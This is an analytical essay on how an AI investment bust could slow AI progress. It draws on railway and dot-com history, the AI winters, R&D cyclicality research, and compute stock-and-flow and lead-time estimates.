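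In a milder scenario, AI might replace many customer-service staff, junior programmers and clerks while remaining poor at choosing and interpreting experiments. That could cause a recession some years before any takeoff, especially if many companies waited for a downturn to reorganise, as Pearce expects. Their spending on AI would help pay for the compute a later takeoff would need.

Politics might slow AI in either version. In Citrini's memo, the government considers a tax on AI inference to support people who have lost their jobs, and protesters block the entrances to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. A tax on inference would make it more expensive to replace office workers with AI and, unless lawmakers made an exception, to use AI for AI research.

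## Past investment booms and research spending in recessions

Simulations of an AI bust depend heavily on assumptions about investment after a crash, and past booms show what investors and builders actually did. Commentators most often compare AI with British railways in the 1840s, American railways around 1873, and telecoms and internet companies in the late 1990s. In all three cases, share prices collapsed and investment fell, but the technology kept gaining users. How far investment fell, and how long after the collapse in share prices, varied widely.

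### British railways in the 1840s

Between 1844 and 1846 promoters founded more than a thousand British railway companies. An investor paid a deposit of about 10% on a new share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company called in as it built the line. The index of railway shares in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) peaked in August 1845 and had fallen 66% by April 1850.

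Railway investment nevertheless kept growing for two years after share prices peaked. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures:

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open | Yearly revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 | £1,890 |
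| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £2,045 |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | 10,433 | £2,530 |

Spending lagged behind share prices because Parliament had to approve each line and construction then took years. Approvals peaked in 1846, at 4,538 miles. Shareholders owed their instalments whatever the share price, and once a company had spent most of the money on a line, finishing it for a small return was better than abandoning it. Builders still completed only about half of the roughly 8,000 miles that Parliament approved during the mania, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

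Investors lost money because the new railway lines cost more and earned less than promoters had promised. Promoters had expected to build at about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year before running expenses, or 10% of the construction cost. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, finds that construction cost 50% to 100% more than promised and that the new lines took in only about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or about 2.5% to 5% of their construction cost. Well-run older railways also suffered, because they had built branches and bought other lines during the boom.

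In Britain, a financial panic in 1847 was followed by a depression in 1848. Railways were only part of the cause, since the economy depended on harvests, and railway investment was still nearly 6% of GDP in 1848. Railway use still kept growing. Total railway revenue rose every year from £6.1 million in 1845 to £23.0 million in 1857, dipped slightly in 1858 and reached £26.4 million in 1860.

### American railways around 1873

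American railway companies raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds, according to Ahamed (2026) in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. They could disappoint shareholders by missing a dividend and survive, but they went bankrupt if they could not pay interest on their bonds. Ahamed puts peak railway spending, in the early 1870s, at nearly 5% of GDP, while the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) puts it closer to 6%.

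The crisis began with the failure of Jay Cooke's bank. Cooke, the best-known banker in the country, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a second railway to the Pacific coast. War between France and Prussia had unsettled the European lenders on whom American railways relied, and a bribery and subsidy scandal had damaged the industry's reputation. By the start of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railway his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time, and on 18 September his bank closed.

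The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Railway shares fell by nearly half between January 1873 and June 1877. In *Corporate bond default risk*, Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2011) calculate that defaults from 1873 to 1875 amounted to 36% of the face value of all US corporate bonds.

Railroad construction began to fall before the Panic of 1873. FRED's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States* (2012) shows that builders added 7,379 miles of line in 1871, 5,870 in 1872 and 4,097 in 1873. They added 1,711 in 1875, 77% less than in 1871, and did not exceed the 1871 figure until 1881.

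Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back by half a decade, which is roughly consistent with the mileage figures. At the 1871 pace, builders would have added about 59,000 miles in the eight years to 1879. They added about 26,000, a shortfall equal to about four and a half years of building at that pace. Many of the missing miles would have duplicated existing lines, however, so the loss to the country was smaller. The network never shrank, and Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads* shows 24% more miles in operation in 1880 than in 1873.

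The depression that followed lasted more than five years. Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016) offers two explanations for its length. Companies may have borrowed too much for investments that would never pay off, or the government may have made a recession worse by keeping money tight. President Grant vetoed a bill to expand the money supply in 1874, and in 1875 Congress committed the country to returning to the gold standard. Railway building had employed about 10% of workers outside farming, according to Virginia Tech, so its decline must have contributed directly.

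Economists disagree about whether the defaults themselves did much damage. *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) compared waves of bond defaults with banking crises in the United States over about 150 years. It found that banking crises reduced output for a long time but default crises had no significant effect, perhaps because large companies could replace bonds with bank loans. But *Off the Rails* (Cotter, 2021) found that railway defaults after 1873 led local banks to lend less. The two findings are compatible if defaults harm the wider economy mainly when they weaken banks. If so, the harm from defaults on data-centre debt would depend largely on how exposed banks are to that debt, directly or through the funds they lend to.

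Freight customers gained from the bust. The price of moving a ton of freight one mile fell by a third between 1873 and 1876, though it had also been falling before the crash (FRED, *Revenue Per Freight Ton-Mile, Seven Railroads for United States*, 2012). Ulmer (1954), in *Long Cycles*, says railway traffic grew quickly and almost without interruption until 1918.

Ulmer also examined how railway investment responded to ordinary recessions between 1910 and 1950. Investment moved in long waves of a decade or more. It fell in only two of the five recessions that occurred while a long wave was rising, but in all five that occurred while one was falling. During the falling waves, it also rose in only two of five recoveries. Railways were a mature industry by then and ten recessions are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a recession that starts outside an industry does much less harm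 if the industry is still expanding than if it has already overbuilt.

### Telecoms and internet companies, 1996 to 2002

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the telecoms boom to a 1996 US law that opened the industry to more competition and to new optical equipment that greatly increased the amount of data a single fibre could carry. These changes also made demand very hard to forecast. US telecom companies increased their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or about 1% of GDP. Businesses of all kinds were also buying computers and software, and total investment in information technology peaked at 4.6% of GDP in the last quarter of 2000, according to Fox.

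Rising share prices helped to pay for this. *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble*, a study for the US Congress, notes that companies could easily borrow or issue new shares while their prices were rising, even though total corporate profits had peaked in 1997. Companies lost this source of money when the market fell. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

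Investment in information technology fell by nearly 17% in 2001, or about 11% after adjusting for falling prices. It rose slightly in 2002, and in 2003 it grew by 21% after the same adjustment. Telecom companies suffered for longer because they had built far more capacity than anyone needed. By one estimate, customers were using only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines in 2002. According to the Richmond Fed, long-distance carriers cut prices to win customers and then could not earn enough to repay their debts.

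The 2001 recession was mild and lasted eight months. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001, yet its sales grew by about 40% between 2000 and 2002.

### What determined how fast investment fell

The three booms differ most in the size and timing of the fall in investment:

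| Boom | Peak yearly investment | Fall in share prices | Fall in investment | Peak of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7.3% of GDP | 66% in five years | 78% in five years | Two years after share prices |
| American railways | 5% to 6% of GDP | Nearly 50% in four years | 77% in four years (miles built) | About two years before the panic |
| US information technology | 4.6% of GDP | 78% in two and a half years | 17% in one year | Some months after share prices |

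How builders raised money explains much of this. British shareholders had already promised to pay, so construction continued for years after they lost enthusiasm. American railways had to keep finding new buyers for their bonds, so building slowed as soon as buyers became scarce. In 2001 much of the spending came from ordinary businesses that needed computers for their daily work, and they postponed purchases rather than cancelling them.

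In the AI boom, the hyperscalers' leases and orders resemble the British instalments, although some may be cancellable. Small data-centre developers resemble the American railways. Few AI buyers resemble the ordinary businesses of 2001, because a handful of companies make most of the purchases and total spending would fall noticeably if two or three of them cut back. Ahamed puts AI investment at 2% to 3% of US GDP, which is below the peak of each of the three booms but well above the peak for telecoms alone.

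### The AI winters

AI research has been through two long funding slumps, which researchers call AI winters. In both, funding fell after disappointment with the technology set in.

Governments paid for most AI research in the 1960s. In 1966 a US committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, and American agencies stopped most of their funding for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved little of what its researchers had promised. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. Britain then withdrew support from AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also cut its AI funding in those years, partly because Congress had told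 it to concentrate on military projects.

The field recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by human specialists. Companies spent heavily on them and on computers built to run the programming language Lisp. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and handled unusual cases poorly. By 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work as Lisp computers for less, and the market for Lisp computers collapsed. DARPA cut its AI spending again soon afterwards.

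A US recession began in November 1973, months after Lighthill's report, and may have deepened the first AI winter. The second AI winter began while the US economy was growing, almost three years before the 1990 recession, so AI funding can collapse without a recession.

The AI winters are poor evidence of how much funding cuts slow research, because progress was already disappointing before the cuts. Similarly, if a stall in AI progress caused a crash today, the lack of money would be only one of the reasons for slow progress afterwards.

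Some important work continued through the second AI winter. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, using methods that are now central to AI. Such projects needed little money, and they benefited from faster computers, which businesses and households funded by buying computers for other purposes. AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a new winter would also reduce funding for better hardware.

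### The technology sell-off of 2022

The most recent test came when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4% during 2022. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 33% that year, and Nvidia's shares lost half their value. The companies' accounts show that capital expenditure at four hyperscalers (in billions of dollars, for calendar years) barely reacted:

| Company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
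|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61 | 64 | 53 |
| Microsoft | 23 | 25 | 35 |
| Alphabet | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| Meta | 19 | 32 | 28 |
| Total | 128 | 152 | 148 |

Their combined spending rose by 19% in the year of the sell-off and fell by about 3% in the next. Amazon made most of its 2023 cut in warehouses and delivery. Nvidia's sales to data centres were about $11 billion in the year to January 2022. They grew to $15 billion the next year, although they were flat in the second half of that year, and reached $47.5 billion the year after.

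AI progress did not visibly slow. OpenAI finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022, then released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 answered 86% of questions correctly on a widely used test of academic knowledge, up from 70% for the previous model. In January 2023, when technology shares were still far below their peak, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI that newspapers put at $10 billion.

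Anthropic survived a more direct shock, the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. People at FTX had provided most of the $580 million Anthropic raised that April, but Anthropic already had the money, and it raised another $450 million in May 2023. By contrast, worldwide venture funding for start-ups fell by about a third in 2022 and by more than a third again in 2023, according to the research firm Crunchbase.

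This is good evidence that a large fall in share prices need not cut spending at companies with plenty of cash. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI progress could survive a spending bust, because none occurred. AI was also cheap by today's standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Even $200 million would have been little more than a thousandth of what the four hyperscalers spent on equipment and buildings in 2022, so they could have protected AI while making deep cuts elsewhere. They could not do that now, because AI is the main reason for their spending. The shock also came from interest rates rather than from doubts about AI, and no recession followed.

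### Research spending over the business cycle

Studies of research and development (R&D) cover many more companies and recessions than the histories of booms do. Companies usually do less research in a recession, although there is a simple argument for expecting them to do more. An engineer who is designing a new product is not helping to make the current one, and the company loses less from this when few customers are buying.

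Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, used national figures and the accounts of listed companies to show that US companies' R&D grew faster when GDP grew faster. This was true even at companies that seemed to have plenty of money, so a shortage of credit could not be the whole reason. Barlevy explains the pattern with a mathematical model in which competitors soon copy a new product, so its inventor wants to launch it when demand is high.

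Suppose an invention earns $10 million a year in a boom and $6 million a year in a slump, and rivals copy it after two years. A company that launches it in a slump earns $12 million, while one that waits for the boom earns $20 million. Waiting is more profitable even if the research costs $3 million less in the slump. If the company could keep its lead for 20 years, two weak years at the start would matter far less.

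Competitors catch up with AI models within months, so by this argument AI research should be very sensitive to the economy. But the companies Barlevy describes can safely wait, while a lab that expects a rival to overtake it may consider a delay more dangerous than launching into a weak market.

*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) followed about 13,000 French companies from 1993 to 2004 and classed those that had failed to pay their suppliers on time as short of credit. At companies with easy access to credit, R&D took up a larger share of total investment when sales were weak. At companies short of credit, the share fell in bad times and rose by less in good times. The researchers found this pattern only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or that own few physical assets to offer as collateral.

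The French result concerns R&D as a share of investment, so it doesn't show that unconstrained companies spent more on research in a slump. If a company cuts its total investment from €100 million to €80 million and raises the share for R&D from 20% to 24%, its R&D spending falls from €20 million to €19.2 million. Still, the distinction between constrained and unconstrained companies resembles the one between labs that rely on outside funding and hyperscalers. The result suggests that a lab relying on outside funding might take a long time to make up for research it cut in a recession.

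Start-ups depend even more on investors' mood. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compares US start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, according to whether many or few others were being funded at the time. Those funded in busy periods were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and patent citations. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that abundant money lets investors try stranger ideas, most of which fail. If so, a crash would remove some of the most original AI companies along with the weak ones.

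*Financial Distancing* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found something similar in US patents filed between 1976 and 2017. Patents that venture-backed companies filed during recessions received fewer citations, were less original and drew less on basic science. The effect was stronger for companies whose backers specialised in young start-ups. Patents are an imperfect measure of AI research because labs publish much of their best work or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

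These effects are usually small compared with the collapse of investment after a boom. American businesses cut their spending on information technology by nearly 17% in 2001, but US industrial R&D fell by only about 4% in 2002, which was the largest one-year decline in the history of the National Science Foundation's survey. Companies are reluctant to dismiss researchers, who take their knowledge with them when they leave. This reluctance protects AI research less than most other research, because so much of an AI lab's research budget pays for computing, which the lab can cut without dismissing anyone.

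### Innovation in the 1930s

In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field found that innovation in the US was rapid during the Great Depression. Productivity, measured as output from the same amounts of labour and capital, grew by more than 2% a year between 1929 and 1941, faster than in any comparable period of the twentieth century. Manufacturers employed about 6,300 people in research in 1927, about 10,900 in 1933 and about 27,800 in 1940.

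Part of the improvement came from using existing equipment better. In 1941 American railways carried slightly more freight than in 1929, with almost a third fewer workers and far fewer locomotives and wagons. An AI lab that could not buy more chips would have a similar reason to get more out of the ones it had.

Field's result gives some reason to expect AI research to survive a crash, but some of the gain came from government spending on roads, which made lorry transport more productive. The result also covers twelve years, including the recovery and the start of rearmament, so it does not show that research did well in the worst years. A chemist in 1935 needed a salary and a laboratory, both of which the Depression had made cheaper. An AI researcher also needs computing power, which a bust might make cheaper too, but only while the existing chips lasted.

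### How far the analogy holds

The most obvious difference between AI and the earlier booms is that chips don't stay useful for as long as railways or fibre. Fox points out that Americans still use some railway infrastructure from 1873 and fibre from the 1990s, but will have little use for a 2025 chip within a decade. After the dot-com crash, new companies could buy fibre cheaply and use it for many years. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* quotes Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would help newcomers in the same way, because the largest companies could still afford the latest ones.

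Because chips become obsolete quickly, however, orders for them could recover faster than orders for fibre did if demand for AI returned. Telecom companies had so much spare fibre that they had little reason to lay more for years, but a surplus of chips would disappear much sooner. Trained researchers, published methods, buildings and power lines would all outlast the chips.

AI also depends more on rising investment than railways did. A railway company that stopped building could still offer much the same service the next year. AI models have improved largely because companies have multiplied the computing power behind them each year. A reader of Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued that a crash would therefore slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because both investment and the number of people entering the field would fall. Todd agreed that a lasting fall in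 investment would slow AI a great deal, but replied that past investment had already determined much of the growth in computing power for the next couple of years, and that new advances might have attracted more money by then. The reader became less worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

Many of the companies now spending on AI, however, are among the most profitable in history, while most American railways in 1872 could not pay a dividend. A company like Microsoft can lose a great deal on AI and survive. But profits from an older business did not stop the established British railways from overbuilding. Fox also found that Oracle's capital expenditure was 46.5% of a year's revenue by mid-2025, a larger share than WorldCom, the most notorious failure of the telecom bust, ever reached in the 1990s.

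Having experienced investors doesn't help much either. Campbell and Turner examined subscriber lists for new British railways and found that women and clergymen, whom popular accounts blame for the mania, provided only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants provided nearly 31%. Most of the money came from people who knew business or finance, but they still misjudged demand.

### A small and selected sample

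Three booms are too few to put a percentage on the chance that the next one ends in a crash. If a large technology boom had only a 60% chance of ending in a crash, three in a row would still do so about 22% of the time. A record of three out of three is therefore compatible with a 40% chance that the next boom won't end in a crash.

A bigger problem is how the booms are selected, because people remember them for their crashes. Smartphones spread rapidly through the recession of 2007 to 2009, but they seldom appear in such comparisons because their boom didn't end in a famous crash. William Quinn and John Turner's history of bubbles, which includes the chapter *Democratising Speculation* on the British railway mania, covers ten episodes since 1720. Only a few of them, such as railways, bicycles and the internet, centred on a new technology, and a book about bubbles would not be expected to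 include booms that ended well.

The British railway mania of the 1830s is the best example of what such lists leave out. Like the mania of the 1840s, it ended in a fall in share prices and a financial panic. Yet railway investment rose from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11 million in 1839, although the economy was depressed for much of that time. The lines made money, and patient investors earned more than they would have from government bonds. Odlyzko thinks it may be the only investment mania of its size to have succeeded. The memory of that success encouraged investors in the 1840s to keep paying for lines that would ruin many of them.

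## How far a fall in spending would reduce available computing power

If companies halved their spending on AI chips and data centres, the compute available to AI labs would keep growing, because the chips already installed would still work. But it would grow much more slowly than in recent years, and labs would soon fall far behind their planned pace.

### The stock-and-flow rule

This rule links yearly spending to the installed stock of compute:

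next year's stock = this year's stock − compute retired + (new spending × compute per dollar)

Owners retire chips that break or no longer earn enough to cover their running costs. Compute per dollar rises as designers improve the chips.

Suppose the stock stands at 100 units after growing 3.3-fold in a year, which is about the average yearly pace that Epoch AI has measured since 2022. Owners retire 20% of the stock each year, and compute per dollar improves by 40% a year. The effect of halving spending then follows in three steps:

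1. A year ago the stock was about 30 units. Owners retired 6 and kept 24, so the past year's spending must have bought about 76.
2. The same spending would buy 40% more next year, or about 106 units. Half of it would buy 53.
3. Of today's 100 units, 80 would still be running, so the stock would reach 133.

The stock would grow by about a third, compared with 230% on trend. To stay on trend, companies would have to add 250 units, which would cost about 2.4 times as much as they spent in the past year. Even level spending would therefore slow growth sharply. Other assumptions give these results:

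| Assumption | Stock after one year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending halves | 133 | 33% |
| Spending stays level | 186 | 86% |
| Spending falls by 80% | 101 | 1% |
| Spending stops | 80 | −20% |
| Spending halves, and compute per dollar improves by only 30% | 129 | 29% |
| Spending halves, and owners retire a third of the stock each year | 123 | 23% |
| Spending halves, and owners retire nothing | 149 | 49% |
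| Spending halves, and compute per dollar doubles | 156 | 56% |

The stock of computing power would shrink only if spending fell by more than about 80% in a single year. British railway investment fell by 78% after the mania of the 1840s, but that took five years.

A retirement rate of 20% is probably too high for chips this young. After several years of 3.3-fold annual growth, about three-quarters of the compute would be less than a year old, and chips more than five years old would supply well under 1% of it.

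The last row of the table is also plausible in a bust, because Nvidia has high profit margins and could cut its prices to keep customers.

### From slower growth to a delay

On trend, the stock would have reached 133 units in about three months, so a year of halved spending would set it back by about nine months. If spending stayed at the lower level, the delay would keep growing:

| Years after the cut | Stock if spending halves and stays there | Stock on trend | Delay |
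|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 330 | 9 months |
| 2 | 181 | 1,089 | 18 months |
| 3 | 249 | 3,594 | 27 months |

This comparison assumes the trend would have continued without a crash, which is doubtful. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Yearly capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion, or about 3% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

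Growth in computing power may already have slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The example gives the same growth if spending rises by 70% a year, about the recent pace at the hyperscalers. Halving spending for one year would still put computing power about eight months behind that slower trend. This would not necessarily delay AI progress by the same amount, although *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that slower compute growth would postpone some capabilities by years.

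### Projects already under construction

The example also assumes that a spending cut affects the stock in the same year, but chips come into use some time after they are sold. Epoch AI uses a lag of one to two quarters. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year.

Data centres take longer to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and builders have already started several that are due for completion around the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects three of them, Google's Goodnight, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, to hold the equivalent of about 9 million H100s in total by January 2028. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute, by the end of 2025, so these three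 sites would add nearly half that amount.

Contracts for such projects would limit the slowdown in computing growth in the first year of a bust. In the example, companies had planned to add 250 units in the next year. If contracts required them to take 60% of these, 150 units would still arrive and the stock would grow by 130%. Most of the slowdown would come in the second year.

Todd's argument that past investment has already secured a couple of years of growth depends on this delay, and is more convincing for buildings than for chips. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI campus and arrive last. A company that lost confidence could finish a building and leave it half empty, so the length of the delay depends mainly on which chip orders the company could cancel.

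Todd has also become less confident that the hyperscalers would keep investing after a fall in share prices. He had expected this because their revenues vary little with the economy. He now notes that, compared with when he first wrote, debt funds much more of the investment and capital spending is far higher relative to revenue.

### Why larger projects take longer

Lead times could slow the growth of compute even without a crash. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a lab has to wait for compute at different levels of investment:

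| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

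On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The delay is so long because investors prefer to fund expansion in small steps, seeing what customers will pay for the resulting models before deciding whether to fund the next step. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A project a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

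Each step can therefore start only after the previous one ends, so the delays add up. Suppose a lab expands its compute 2.2-fold in each step, and a step takes a year at today's scale. If a tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the length of a step, each step takes about four months longer than the last. Five steps would take the lab from $15 billion of compute to about $770 billion, with delays of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in all.

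Epoch AI is confident that lead times will slow the growth of compute but far less sure by how much. Its main estimate is that a tenfold increase in compute adds a year to lead times, but when discussing uncertainty it starts from eight months and calls four months plausible. Lead times could be shorter if better tests predicted a model's commercial value, because investors might not need to wait for a product. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a government determined to win a race could spend heavily to save time. The estimate covers a lab's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing quickly for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share.

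### The forecast against what companies have built

Fifteen months later, the leading labs show no sign of the slowdown. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, so 2.2-fold annual growth would have raised that to about $29 billion a year by mid-2026. Instead, it committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

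Construction has also been faster than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI's lead-time analysis put Hyperion's completion in late 2029 or 2030, but its later tracking puts it around the start of 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open in March 2026, and the site was running by mid-April.

Other evidence fits the forecast better. The size of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

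Delays are also becoming common. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that up to half of that year's planned capacity could be delayed. In October, 아이뉴스24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026) cited a Financial Times count of at least 47 large US projects that had stalled, been withdrawn or failed to win approval during the year. The causes included power shortages, slow permits and trouble raising money.

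Epoch AI was therefore too pessimistic about 2026, at least for the leading labs. Its claim about much larger projects is still untested, because no lab has reached the $300 billion scale at which labs would need new chip factories.

Delays in building those factories could also limit computing power long after a crash ended. Suppose chip makers became nervous in 2027 and put off new factories for two years. With a lead time of four to five years, chips due in about 2032 would not arrive until 2034. Labs could then be short of compute even if investors regained confidence by 2029.

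### Who would hold the compute

A smaller world supply would matter less to frontier labs if they could take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates what five of them used at the end of 2025:

| Lab | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rents from cloud companies |
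| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Mostly Meta's own chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX's own chips |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million. The number in operation worldwide was between 12 million and 16 million, depending on how quickly owners installed new chips, so the five labs used roughly 40% to 50% of the total. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses some to serve cloud customers.

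Suppose two labs use 20 of the 100 units in the example. Spending then halves, and the total stock grows to 133 units. If the labs raised their share to 40%, they would have 53 units, almost 2.7 times what they had before, despite the fall in spending. They could double their share only once more, to 80% of the world's supply, and after that their compute could grow little faster than the total.

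Much of the remaining compute is also under long contracts, so a lab would have to persuade other users to give it up. This has happened at least once, in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

### Why a glut could help the labs

A company that builds a data centre needs years of rent to recover its money, but a lab can quickly cut its spending on training and experiments unless it has signed long contracts. If demand for compute collapsed, cloud companies and their lenders would therefore bear most of the losses, and labs would pay lower rents.

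In a severe glut, owners would accept any rent that covered their running costs. In the earlier payback example, those costs were a quarter of the revenue needed, so rents could fall by almost three-quarters. A lab that had lost half its budget could then rent nearly twice as much compute as before.

However, a fall in demand would first have to eliminate the existing shortage of chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year, and in *Is a compute crunch coming?* it expected supply to become even tighter. For example, if customers wanted 120 chips and only 100 existed, demand would have to fall by more than a sixth before any chips stood idle.

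Labs with long leases would also gain less than the argument implies. Anthropic would keep paying the old price under its five-year chip leases, while a rival without such contracts rented at the new, lower price. Google and Meta would save little on the chips they already own, and their parent companies would bear the loss in value.

Some suppliers of computing power might fail. By October 2026 some of CoreWeave's bonds were trading at distressed prices, and 아이뉴스24 reports that industry executives expect the hundreds of small companies that rent out AI chips to shrink to between 7 and 10. If a supplier went bankrupt, whoever bought its chips could still use them. Bankruptcy would be a bigger problem if the supplier had not finished building a data centre. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, which has yet to secure funding for a site in West Virginia. Anthropic could lose that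 future capacity even if its own finances stayed strong.

In a bust, the strongest owners would probably end up with more of the AI compute. Five hyperscalers already owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google gives about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, so if outside customers left, it could give their chips to DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic have no similar reserve of chips. A bust might therefore shift research compute towards labs inside large companies without reducing the total by much.

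### Research or paying customers

A lab short of money might also have to use more of its compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

Suppose a lab rents 100 units for $10 billion a year. It uses 50 for research and 50 to serve customers, who pay it $7.5 billion. Investors cover the $2.5 billion gap, leaving aside salaries and other costs. If they stop paying, the lab could respond in several ways:

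| Response | Units left for research |
|---|---|
| Find more customers and move 17 units to serve them | 33 |
| Find no new customers and give up 25 units | 25 |
| Negotiate a 25% cut in rent | 50 |

The lab loses a third of its research compute if demand is strong, and half if demand is weak and rents don't fall. A bust could therefore cut research sharply even if the world's stock of compute kept growing.

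A fall in demand could also increase the computing power available for research. If a lab lost customers but still had investors and a fixed lease, some of its inference chips would sit idle, and researchers could use them at little extra cost. This depends largely on whether the lab's backers keep funding it. The large technology companies would survive a bust, but they might stop investing in labs that had cost them a lot, and investors who pay in instalments could withhold the next payment.

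### Whether China would gain

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (Chatham House, 2025) argues that China is better placed than the United States to withstand a bust. Chinese AI draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private money, and universities and smaller companies do more of the work than in the United States. Chinese developers have also favoured smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download.

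After a crash, American AI companies might lay off staff, raise prices and focus on selling to governments and wealthy customers. Chinese companies could then sell cheap AI to developing countries, as they did with mobile phones, solar panels and electric vehicles. Customers who had built Chinese systems into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch.

Chatham House based its argument partly on the view that language models were reaching a plateau, but the models kept improving quickly in 2026. The argument is also mainly about market share, and selling more cheap AI abroad would not give Chinese labs the chips to train the most capable models.

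China is severely short of chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. If an American bust halved Nvidia's output that year, Huawei's would still be less than a quarter of what Nvidia produced.

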